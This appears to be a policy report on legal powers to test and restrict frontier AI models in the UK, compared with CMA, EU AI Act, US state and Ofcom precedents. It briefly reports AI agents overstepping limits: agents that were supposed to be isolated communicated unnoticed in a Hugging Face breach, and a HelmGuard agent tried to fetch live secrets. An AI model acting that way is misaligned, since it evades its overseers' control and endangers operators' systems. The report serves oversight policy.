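Until recently, the CMA had to ask a court to enforce a commitment under the Competition Act. The *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* added fines of up to 5% of turnover for a breach, and the CMA must now explain the possible consequences of a breach before it accepts a commitment. This seems fair, since the company gives up the chance to be cleared in exchange for a quicker end to the case.

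A merger undertaking is usually a promise to sell part of a business, and the company can normally offer one only within five working days of the CMA's first decision. A similar deadline would help AISI, because a developer could otherwise negotiate until its release date.

The voluntary requirement is the easiest to adapt to AI because the FCA does not have to suspect the firm of breaking the law. A firm might agree to stop taking new customers while it fixes its fraud checks. The firm applies for the requirement, but often knows that the FCA will probably impose one otherwise.

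### Google's Privacy Sandbox commitments

Google's promises about its Chrome browser are a useful precedent for AI because they covered a product still in development. Google planned to stop Chrome accepting third-party cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise the same person on different websites. It planned to replace them with its own tools, the Privacy Sandbox. Rival advertising companies complained to the CMA in autumn 2020 that they would lose the data they needed while Google kept its own. Some asked the CMA for an immediate order to protect them.

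The CMA opened a Competition Act investigation in January 2021 and sent Google a summary of its concerns in February. Google submitted draft commitments in March and a formal offer in May. The CMA consulted the public on that offer in June, decided it needed improvement, and consulted on a new version in November. It accepted the final version on 11 February 2022, eight and a half months after the formal offer (CMA, *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google*, 2022).

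Google promised not to design the new tools to favour its own advertising business, and to limit how that business used people's data. It also promised to involve the CMA in designing tests of the tools and to publish the results. It agreed to a standstill of at least 60 days before removing the cookies, so that the CMA could reopen the case if it still had concerns. The commitments bound Google's whole corporate group for six years.

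In return, the CMA ended its investigation without deciding whether Google had broken the law, and gave up its power to impose an interim order. It could reopen the case if circumstances changed materially, or if it suspected a breach or suspected that Google had given it incomplete, false or misleading information. An AI statute should copy the last ground, because a developer may know much more about its model than the regulator does when they agree on terms.

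Google also had to appoint a monitoring trustee, an independent body that checks whether a company keeps its promises. It chose ING Bank, which the CMA approved in March 2022. In September, the CMA approved S-RM, a consultancy, as the trustee's technical expert. The CMA said the expert would mainly analyse who had access to data within Google's systems and how the data moved around. The CMA reported that Google also made internal changes, such as guidelines on contact between its Chrome and advertising staff.

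S-RM's role is perhaps the closest British precedent for an embedded evaluator. Unlike the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host, S-RM worked under commitments that Google could not withdraw by itself. But it was appointed more than seven months after the commitments began. An AI regulator should approve a list of evaluators in advance, or a developer could release several models before an evaluator started work.

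The trustee found no breaches that it needed to report in its first review, and the CMA's case page, *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, records none in the last quarter of 2024. Google may have complied, or the trustee may have missed something. The commitments were also never fully tested, because Google did not go ahead with the plan they were meant to control.

In July 2024 Google said it would keep third-party cookies and ask users whether they wanted to restrict them. The CMA still had concerns, and it spent months discussing changes to the commitments with Google. In April 2025 Google dropped the plan to ask users, and in May it asked the CMA to release it from the commitments. All 15 organisations that responded to the CMA's consultation objected, several arguing that Google could change its mind again.

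The CMA released Google from its commitments in October 2025, after three years and eight months. The CMA (2025) reasoned that its concerns had depended on Google's plan to remove cookies, and that keeping the commitments as a precaution would burden Google, the CMA and others for no material benefit. The CMA could investigate again if Google revived the plan.

That was reasonable for cookies, since a new investigation could probably start before Google had finished changing Chrome, but it would be riskier for AI. A developer might promise to let AISI test any model that can act on the open internet, and then say it has no plans to build another. If the regulator releases the developer from its promise and the plans change, AISI may not find out until the model is on sale. It would be safer to suspend the testing duty while there is nothing to test, but keep a duty to report any change of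 plan.

### What would make a developer offer an undertaking?

Google had good reason to negotiate. If the CMA had found that Google had abused a dominant position, it could have fined the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and imposed rules on its conduct. An AI developer faces no comparable threat from AISI.

The CMA can accept commitments under the Competition Act only to address competition concerns, so it could not drop an investigation into a chatbot's pricing in exchange for a developer's promise to let AISI test its models for biological weapons risks. Ministers could threaten legislation, but the threat may be weak because they have been promising it since 2024. They could also refuse to buy AI from a developer that breaks its commitments, though government contracts are unlikely to be a large part of £40 billion in revenue.

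AISI could also sign a contract with a developer, which would not need an Act. AISI would agree to test the developer's models, and the developer would agree to supply them. If the developer then refused, the government would struggle to show that it had lost money, so it might win little in damages. A court could order the developer to perform the contract but might be reluctant to supervise weeks of technical cooperation.

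Parliament would therefore have to create the access notice and the hold on release before the threat could be credible. The regulator could then offer a developer a concession in return for an undertaking. For example, it might reduce the hold from 15 working days to five if embedded evaluators had already spent months testing earlier versions of the model. Releasing two weeks earlier would be worth about £8 million in British revenue to the hypothetical developer, or about £150 million if it launched everywhere on the same day.

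A developer would have another reason to agree to an undertaking, because it could help to choose the terms. It knows which of its systems an outsider can safely be given access to and which tests duplicate its own. But a regulator short of staff might accept a weak offer to avoid a dispute. Publishing the proposed terms for comment would help to prevent this, as the two rounds of consultation in Google's case did, although the consultation would have to be limited to ten working days.

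### How the CMA writes rules for one company

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can impose a conduct requirement on a company without waiting for it to offer an undertaking. But it must first designate the company as having "strategic market status".

The company must carry out a digital activity linked to the UK, for example one with a significant number of British users. The company or its group must have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The company must also have substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, which the CMA assesses by looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance, perhaps because many other businesses depend on it.

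The CMA has nine months to investigate a company, including time for a public consultation. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided not to designate the company. The CMA's first designations took almost the full nine months. A designation lasts five years, although the CMA can end it early after another investigation.

The CMA must consult on each conduct requirement it wants to impose, and can do so while it consults on the designation. A requirement must be proportionate and serve at least one of three objectives: fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also belong to one of 13 permitted types. Five oblige the company to do something, such as trade on reasonable terms, and eight stop it from doing something, such as using data unfairly.

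Safety testing is not one of the 13 types. The closest type obliges a company to give users clear and accurate information, so the CMA could perhaps make a designated chatbot company tell its users whether AISI had tested the latest model. Ministers can change the list with Parliament's approval, but not the three objectives, and protecting the public from a nerve agent does not fit easily within any of them. Parliament would need to pass a new Act or amend this one to require testing for that purpose.

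If the CMA reasonably suspects that a company has broken a requirement, it can open an investigation, which should finish within six months. It must consider the company's response and close the case if the conduct benefits users enough to outweigh the harm to competition and meets several other conditions. An AI statute should leave out this exemption, because nearly every developer could argue that its model was useful, and nobody could weigh the benefits against dangers that the developer had not let anyone measure.

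If the CMA finds a breach, it can make an enforcement order to stop it, prevent another or address the damage. In urgent cases it can make an interim order during the investigation. It can do so without first hearing from the company if a hearing would make the order substantially less effective. Penalties apply to breaches of both interim and final orders, according to Better Regulation's *Penalties for failure to comply with competition requirements* (2024).

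### A testing requirement for the hypothetical developer

If Parliament gave an AI regulator a similar power, its requirement for the hypothetical developer might read as follows:

1. The developer must give AISI the version of each new frontier model that it intends to release, with the access listed in a schedule, at least 15 working days before any outside customer can use it.
2. It must host three evaluators from a list the regulator has approved, and let them see models in training, internal safety results and plans for release.
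3. It must pay the evaluators' costs, but it may not dismiss them or restrict what they tell the regulator.
4. It must tell the regulator within one working day if it finds that a model has acted outside its authorised limits.
5. It must state publicly, on the day of release, whether AISI completed its tests.
6. The requirement lasts for two years. The regulator must review it every six months.

The notice would also give the regulator's reasons and the expected benefits, as the CMA's notices must. The schedule would contain the technical details from the draft access notice, such as the volume of queries and the versions to supply.

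The second point would probably be the most valuable, because a developer could not easily give a harmless version of the model to evaluators who had watched it train the real one. It might also partly solve the problem of American export controls. The June directive barred only foreign nationals, so an American evaluator could have continued working in San Francisco, though the US government might still have stopped the evaluator from sending detailed results to London.

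Point three is included because an evaluator may hesitate to report bad news if the developer can remove them. There is a precedent for this kind of protection in the Giphy case, where part of Facebook's fine was for changing its chief compliance officer without the CMA's consent.

### What transfers to AI, and what does not

Tailored requirements suit frontier AI because there are few developers and they release models in different ways. The hypothetical developer hosts its own models, so the regulator could accept a short hold and rely on its power to order a restriction later. A developer that publishes its weights would need a longer hold. If another developer had weak security, the regulator might instead require it to protect its weights better before evaluators arrived.

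But if every requirement is different, the developer with the best lawyers may get the lightest one, and its competitors will complain. A common minimum, including the 15 days and the ban on misleading AISI, would reduce this problem, and the regulator would not have to negotiate every term with each developer.

The CMA's power to revise its requirements is also helpful, since a list of dangerous capabilities may be out of date within months. However, the CMA must consult the public before it imposes or changes a requirement. That would be a mistake for some AI tests, because consulting openly on a new test for weapons skills, for example, could reveal the questions to developers and to people looking for ideas. The regulator should be able to change the technical schedule after giving the developer ten working days to comment in private.

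The economic test for designation does not suit a frontier AI testing regime. The hypothetical developer would easily pass the turnover test, but a laboratory with no sales would fail it, however dangerous its model. Market power is also a poor guide to danger. The leading developer in Epoch AI's index changes so often that it would be hard to show that any developer's technical lead will last five years. A popular chatbot might keep its users for longer than that, but its popularity would not show that it could help someone make a weapon.

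A better criterion would be what a developer's models can do, or how much computing power it used to train them. Computing power is easier to measure before training finishes, but efficient training methods could let a dangerous model fall below a computing threshold. The statute could use computing power as a first filter and let the regulator add developers whose models performed near the frontier on a published set of tests.

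The CMA's procedure would also be too slow. Designating a company takes nine months and investigating a breach takes six, for a total of 15 months even if the CMA writes the requirement during the designation investigation. For AI, the common minimum should apply as soon as a developer passes the threshold, and the regulator could add tailored terms later. A developer that thought it was below the threshold could ask for a decision within 20 working days, but should have to comply in the meantime.

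### The Treasury's critical third parties

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if a failure in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The supplier does not need to have market power. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then oversee those services together. They can demand information from the supplier, and make and enforce rules for it.

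The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered parts of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle that provide cloud computing, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents to the regulators, according to Verdict. The Treasury consults the supplier and the three regulators before deciding on a designation, and it can designate any number of suppliers.

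This is a better model for designation than the CMA's because it depends on how much damage a company could cause. It also leaves the choice of companies to ministers and the technical oversight to regulators. An AI statute could divide the work in a similar way and let AISI advise on both the choice and the oversight. The Tony Blair Institute argued that AISI should not become a regulator itself, because that would threaten its position as a trusted technical body.

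The power was still slow to take effect. The rules for critical third parties came into force in January 2025, but they bind only companies that the Treasury has designated, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) explains. They therefore bound nobody for the first 18 months. If ministers have to choose each company, they can also delay the choice, especially when the US government objects. An automatic threshold for frontier developers would leave less room for delay.

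The Commons Treasury Committee recommended earlier in 2026 that the Treasury use its existing power to designate AI and cloud providers, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). If enough British banks came to depend on the hypothetical developer's model, the Treasury could probably designate the developer. The regulators could then ask what would happen to the banks if the model failed or the developer withdrew it.

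The financial regulators could not use the power as a general safety test, because they oversee only the services a company provides to the financial sector, and an unreleased model provides none. They would also be more concerned about the model going offline than about what a terrorist might learn from it, and might resist an order to switch it off.

Three of the four companies the Treasury designated are European subsidiaries of American groups, and the fourth is Oracle's British company. Designating subsidiaries works for cloud services because they supply the British banks. But a testing requirement, like the access notice, would have to name the American parent.

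## Powers written for AI in EU law, US state law and UK bills

No British statute yet gives a regulator powers designed for frontier models. The EU has such powers, and some American states have passed laws with penalties for developers. The UK government has proposed an AI clause for a cybersecurity bill, but parliamentary committees, individual MPs and peers, and campaigners want to go much further.

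### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind popular chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. National regulators cannot impose penalties under these rules.

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, although the developer can argue otherwise and the Commission can add models below the threshold. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a model well before its release,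 whereas AISI has no legal right to know that a model exists.

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's safety documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer's lawyers can reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they say.

Article 92 gives the EU a power of access to models that British law lacks. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it. The Commission can demand access through an application programming interface (API), the connection that lets other software query a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An official could therefore attack the model directly, whereas the CMA and Ofcom can only require a company to run a test, or watch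 the company run one. The wording probably covers a version of the model without safety filters, though a developer could dispute that.

However, the AI Office cannot routinely demand this access for every new model. It must consult a board of member state representatives, and it can demand access only if the developer's documents have not settled whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, perhaps after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The draft access notice for AISI would not require either ground.

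Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can require measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Act calls these "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding and so close the matter. These commitments are very similar to the undertakings that the CMA accepts, except that the Commission can already threaten an AI developer with harsher measures.

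Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that manufacturers have under EU product law. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The hypothetical developer could therefore face a fine of up to £1.2 billion, about four times the £307 million it might save by avoiding a four-week delay. It would be liable if it intentionally or negligently refused access, withheld information, gave a misleading answer or ignored a request to withdraw its model. The article provides for no daily penalty, but the Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets the fine.

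### Could the Commission test a model before release?

The Act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Suppose the hypothetical developer plans to release its model in the EU and Britain on the same day, 20 working days from now. The Commission could ask for its safety results on day 1, but would then have to read the answer, find it inadequate, consult the board, request access and run its tests. It probably could not finish by day 20, and the developer might argue that some of these powers do not apply until the model is on the EU market.

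A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Developers that sign it promise to give the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model, normally by the time of release, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act but can show its compliance in other ways.

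The Act is a good precedent for a British drafter on access and withdrawal, but a poor one on a standstill. The Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how well they work.

### American states and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for the hypothetical developer.

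New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators originally passed in 2025 had maximums of $10 million and $30 million, and would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Neither state's law lets officials take a model for testing or delay its release. Small fines may be enough to enforce a duty to publish, because anyone can see whether a developer has published its framework, and failing to do so would be embarrassing. They would not persuade a developer to accept a test that might cost it hundreds of millions of pounds.

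Congress is considering a much harsher penalty. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. A developer that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million (roughly £15 million) a day, more than the £11 million a day that the hypothetical developer would lose from a worldwide delay. The bill was still in committee in late November.

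The bill also leaves a gap by excluding incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covering only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A British law should cover incidents during testing. Otherwise, it could miss a repeat of this breach, which has done more than any other case to create demand for the law.

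The state laws may not remain in their present form. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors published an outline of a revised version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal rules, but the text had not appeared.

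### The UK government's AI clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates rules that have applied to Britain's essential services since 2018. At the Lords second reading on 14 July, the minister said the bill would extend those rules to large data centres, companies that control major flows of electricity to smart appliances, and larger managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT (Westminster Brief). Organisations covered by the bill would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

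The minister's list did not include frontier developers. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones later proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. The probing amendment was meant to find out whether the bill already covered generative AI models, which suggests the answer was not obvious.

In the autumn, the government moved towards covering AI incidents. On 12 October it announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It would explore strengthening the bill and look for ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were also working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. Ministers tabled the AI clause a week after the announcement. Peers added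 it to the bill, and MPs then debated it.

Commentators have described the clause very differently. Five days after ministers tabled it, Smith wrote that it would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models. Ministers could impose sanctions on companies that refused. Miller's opinion article *Cyber security*, written after the Commons debate, describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent.

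The two accounts may be more compatible than they seem, because Miller concentrates on when the government can act and Smith on what it can do. Miller's account of the trigger is more convincing, because Miller quotes specific wording and the account fits the clause's stated purpose of learning from AI cyber incidents. Smith may still be right about tests, since an investigator trying to learn why an agent escaped would probably want to run it again. On this reading, the clause lets the government investigate incidents but gives it no general power to test new models.

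Smith's argument about who is covered depends on the bill's rules for critical suppliers. A regulator can designate a company as critical if it supplies an essential service and an incident affecting it could cause serious disruption. A developer whose model helps to run the electricity network might qualify, but one that sells only chatbot subscriptions to the public probably would not, even if its model were more dangerous.

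The bill also has general provisions on information and fines, which were clauses 20 and 21 of the original version (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). If the 4% maximum that Baroness Lloyd described to peers applied to defying the AI clause, the hypothetical developer could be fined up to £1.6 billion, more than under the EU's Act.

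Telecompaper reports that the government plans to consult the industry and then set much of the detail in secondary legislation, meaning regulations that ministers make under an Act. Peers were already uneasy about how much the bill left to ministers. Following a Lords committee's recommendation, Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would have removed a power to change by regulation what official reports on the legislation must cover. A power to decide which AI companies must answer questions deserves at least as much scrutiny.

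The Commons debate did little to clarify the clause. According to Miller, when Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what it would cover, he said he might have to write to her. The clause may still be useful, but a regulator will find it hard to enforce a power if the minister proposing it cannot readily say when it would apply.

### What the clause would miss

Miller objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. A business that let an agent work for months without monitoring it might therefore argue that it had lost none. A court could reject that argument, especially as the clause also refers to loss of control. Parliament could prevent the argument by covering any agent that acts outside its authorised limits, whether or not anyone was monitoring it.

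His point about near misses is stronger. His company, HelmGuard, found that one of its agents had tried to fetch secrets from its live systems, and its defences stopped the attempt. Because there was no incident, any report would have been voluntary. HelmGuard works in AI security and might benefit from stricter monitoring rules, but the example is a good one because a failed attempt can reveal the same flaw in a model as a successful one.

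The clause would do even less for pre-deployment testing, because the government would have no incident to investigate while the hypothetical developer prepares its release. If an agent built on the model escaped its operator's control on day 40 and disrupted a British water company, the government could then demand to know what had gone wrong. Its findings might improve the tests for the next model, but AISI would still need the developer's permission to run them.

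Investigators could share some of the information they gathered, but Telecompaper says the government would limit international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This should allow cooperation with AISI's American counterpart, but it would exclude some countries with AI safety institutes, such as Japan, and might delay warnings about dangerous models in use there.

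The bill seems not to have become law by the start of December. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, published on 1 December, the day after Burnham gave evidence to MPs, still described it as "upcoming".

### Stronger British proposals

Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments to the bill (12, 85 and 86) on statutory powers for AISI. They were partly a response to the Hugging Face attack, in which about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged some 70,000 messages and files without anyone noticing (Mondaq). Giving AISI its own powers would be simpler than creating another body, but AISI could lose developers' trust as a result.

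Lord Birt argued that the bill was too narrow because it covered only 12 sectors. He wanted an Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend extending the rules to new sectors as threats emerged. Such an office could respond to an attack on an industry Parliament had not anticipated, but it would still start from the organisation under attack rather than the AI model.

The Commons business committee's November report is the most complete plan. It lists ten weaknesses in the present system, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of powers to halt unsafe development or deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, the committee proposes that ministers decide which risks society should accept, AISI provide technical evidence, and a new regulator enforce the rules.

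The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access". A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

Some of these powers would be much easier to use than others. A British regulator could delay sales to British customers, but it would struggle to pause a training run in Texas. A condition on British sales, like the one suggested earlier for internal use, could require the developer to tell the regulator about the run, but it couldn't give the regulator control over it. "Meaningful access" would also need a definition, because a developer could reasonably claim to have provided it by giving the regulator the version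 its customers use.

The Ada Lovelace Institute has a similar plan for compulsory access and release conditions. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants a single regulator and a comprehensive AI bill, but its main concern is the gaps between existing regulators. A comprehensive bill would probably take longer to draft than one limited to frontier testing.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It would also monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources needed to build such systems. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the earlier emergency shutdown amendment, introduced it in September as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law without government support.

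The *UK ASI Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted, defines the systems it covers by what they can do. It applies to an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. "Circumvent" is a fairly low bar, so a model that could reliably hack government networks might arguably qualify, even if nobody would call it superintelligent.

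A regulator could also find it hard to apply the definition before a disaster. No safe test shows directly whether a system can defeat an army, so officials would have to rely on tests of narrower skills, such as hacking and deception. An enforceable ban would therefore need a power to access systems for testing and some threshold in those narrower tests.

The rules on precursors are more practical. A precursor must be measurable, essential to a process that materially contributes to superintelligence, and of a type that ministers have specified in regulations. Advanced AI chips are an obvious candidate. An inspector can count chips in a British data centre more easily than judge whether a model could subvert the police, but most of the chips that matter are in other countries.

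| Tool | UK clause or proposal | Nearest EU power |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | Government's AI clause, after an incident | Article 91 |
| Access to models for testing | Commons business committee; Ada Lovelace Institute; perhaps the AI clause, after an incident | Article 92 |
| Statutory powers for AISI | Lord Tarassenko's amendments | The Commission's AI Office has its own powers |
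| Pause in training | Commons business committee | No express power |
| Delay or conditions before release | Commons business committee; Ada Lovelace Institute (conditions) | No automatic standstill |
| Ban on a type of system | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | No ban on general-purpose models by capability |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Commons business committee | Article 93 |
| Incident reporting | Commons business committee, including near misses | Article 55, for serious incidents |
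| Control of computing resources | Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill | Notification above the training threshold |
| Separate regulator | Commons business committee; Ada Lovelace Institute; Joint Committee on Human Rights | None; the Commission enforces the rules itself |

### Why the government is holding back

The government's longest-standing argument is that existing laws already apply to AI. In February, answering a question about cyber threats, Baroness Lloyd gave data protection, competition, equality and online safety law as examples (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AI companies do have to obey these laws, but none of the four lets a regulator test an unreleased model for its ability to carry out a cyberattack.

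Ministers also prefer specialist regulators to a single one and have resisted proposals for a central body during the bill's passage, according to Mondaq. This approach makes sense for a bank or a hospital that uses AI, because its regulator understands the industry, but less so for a general-purpose model, which could create the same danger in every industry at once. The business committee's plan would keep the specialist regulators and create a new body only for the developers.

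A more practical concern is that these powers are hard to draft. The government said in October that it would work through the details of any new measures with Parliament, technical experts and operators. The trouble with the AI clause suggests this caution is justified. A hastily drafted access power could leave out the version of a model without filters, or let the developer choose the timetable, and Parliament might not return to the subject for years.

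Burnham's preference for agreeing international principles before passing national law is harder to defend because of the timing. A common standard would reduce the risk that developers avoid Britain, and the G20 presidency will give Britain some influence over that standard. But the business committee argues that seeking an agreement must not delay safeguards at home, and the summit meant to agree the Manchester Compact is about a year away.

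That is a long wait given how quickly AI is improving at cyber tasks. AISI found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro. If the doubling time stayed at five months, the tasks AI could complete would become more than five times as long between Burnham's evidence and the summit.

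## Ofcom's enforcement record under the Online Safety Act

The powers written for AI are too new to have much of an enforcement record, but Ofcom has been enforcing the Online Safety Act since March 2025. It has often done so against companies that have British users but no staff, servers or money in Britain. A frontier developer could be in a similar position.

### Investigations, fines and payments

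By October 2025 Ofcom had opened 21 investigations into the providers of 69 sites and apps, according to SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025). A year later Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, told MPs that the number of investigations had reached 41 and that more than half were closed, according to LBC's *Tech firms have paid just two of 11 online safety fines*.

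The best account of Ofcom's fines is its online safety director's letter to a Lords committee on 6 October, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), which counts 31 fines against 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. On 30 November Ofcom fined four more pornography providers a total of £875,000, according to Cybernews' *Ofcom hits porn sites with $1.1M in fines over age verification failures*, bringing the total to 15 providers and about £8 million.

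By October only two providers had paid their fines, and their £135,000 was less than 2% of the total fined. Itai Tech, which ran a site for making fake nude images, paid £55,000. The remaining £80,000 matches the fine on First Time Videos, a pornography company, reported in *FTVGirls Owner Fined £80,000 by Ofcom for AV Failures* (McGrady, 2026).

Ofcom has been much more successful at changing what companies do. Later in October, Dawes said that nine of the 11 had either introduced the protections Ofcom wanted or withdrawn from the UK (LBC's *Ofcom ‘chasing down’ unpaid social media fines*). Four had left, four had put measures in place, and one had done both.

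The table shows the main cases. The fines exclude daily penalties.

| Provider | Opened | Decision | Breach | Fine | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 10 June 2025 | 13 October 2025 | Ignoring two information notices | £20,000 | 125 |
| AVS Group | 30 July 2025 | 3 December 2025 | Inadequate age checks; unanswered notice | £1.05 million | 126 |
| Kick Online | Late July 2025 | 11 February 2026 | No adequate age checks; unanswered notice | £830,000 | About 195 |
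| 8579 LLC | Late July 2025 | 20 February 2026 | No adequate age checks; unanswered notice | £1.4 million | About 205 |
| 4chan | 10 June 2025 | 19 March 2026 | No age checks, adequate risk assessment or required terms of service | £520,000 | 282 |
| Youngtek | September 2025 | 26 May 2026 | No adequate age checks; unanswered notice | £600,000 | About 250 |
| Provider of Fapello | 19 November 2025 | 8 July 2026 | No adequate age checks; unanswered notice | £630,000 | 231 |
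| Provider of Porntrex | 19 November 2025 | 30 November 2026 | No adequate age checks; unanswered notice | £285,000 | 376 |
| X | 12 January 2026 | None by 2 December 2026 | Suspected failure to protect users from illegal content | None | 324 so far |

### 4chan

4chan is an American discussion board whose users post anonymously. On 14 April 2025 Ofcom sent it an information notice asking for 4chan's assessment of the risk of illegal content on the site, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). 4chan did not reply, and Ofcom opened an investigation in June. Ofcom then emailed a second notice, with copies to 4chan's press and advertising addresses, but 4chan did not answer that either.

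The second notice asked for 4chan's worldwide revenue, which Ofcom needs to work out the maximum fine for a large company. A company that ignores such a notice makes its penalty harder to calculate. An AI statute should let the regulator estimate a developer's revenue if the developer will not provide it.

In August Ofcom told 4chan that it intended to impose a fine. Two weeks later 4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, DC, arguing that Ofcom's demands interfered with their constitutional rights. In October Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. This was Ofcom's first fine under the Act, and it came six months after the first notice, even though nobody disputed that 4chan had failed to answer.

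In its second decision, in March 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan £450,000 for having no effective age checks, £50,000 for its missing risk assessment and £20,000 for its terms of service. It also threatened further penalties totalling £800 a day, which would have added £48,000 by their end date of 1 June. 4chan refused to pay. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied to Ofcom with an AI-generated picture of a hamster. He told LBC that this was a lawyers' joke that papers not properly served are useful only as hamster bedding.

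The American judge dismissed the lawsuit on 15 September 2026. He held that Ofcom had foreign sovereign immunity, which generally protects government bodies from lawsuits in another country's courts (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He said the forums were trying to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*).

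The shield could still help 4chan. The judge noted that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could ask the courts to protect it. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), 4chan's lawyer interprets this as a warning that Ofcom would lose. That is an advocate's interpretation, and the judge did not have to decide the point. But Dawes has accepted that Ofcom will not recover some of its fines if foreign courts obstruct enforcement.

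If the hypothetical developer ignored an access notice on day 1 and the regulator took as long as Ofcom did with 4chan, the model would be on sale for about five months before the first fine.

### AVS Group

AVS Group runs 18 pornography websites. The duty to check that visitors are adults took effect on 25 July 2025, and Ofcom began investigating AVS five days later. AVS had some form of age check, but Ofcom did not consider it highly effective, the standard the Act requires (Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom fines adult website provider £1 million for not having robust age*). AVS also failed to answer an information notice.

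On 3 December Ofcom fined AVS £1 million for the age checks and £50,000 for the unanswered notice. According to Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025), AVS had three days to fix its remaining sites, or it would owe £1,000 a day until mid-March. It also had to send Ofcom a complete list of its sites immediately, or owe £300 a day until the start of February. If AVS did neither, the daily penalties would come to about £119,000. The fine alone was almost eight times the total Ofcom had collected from everyone by October 2026, so AVS had not paid it in full by then.

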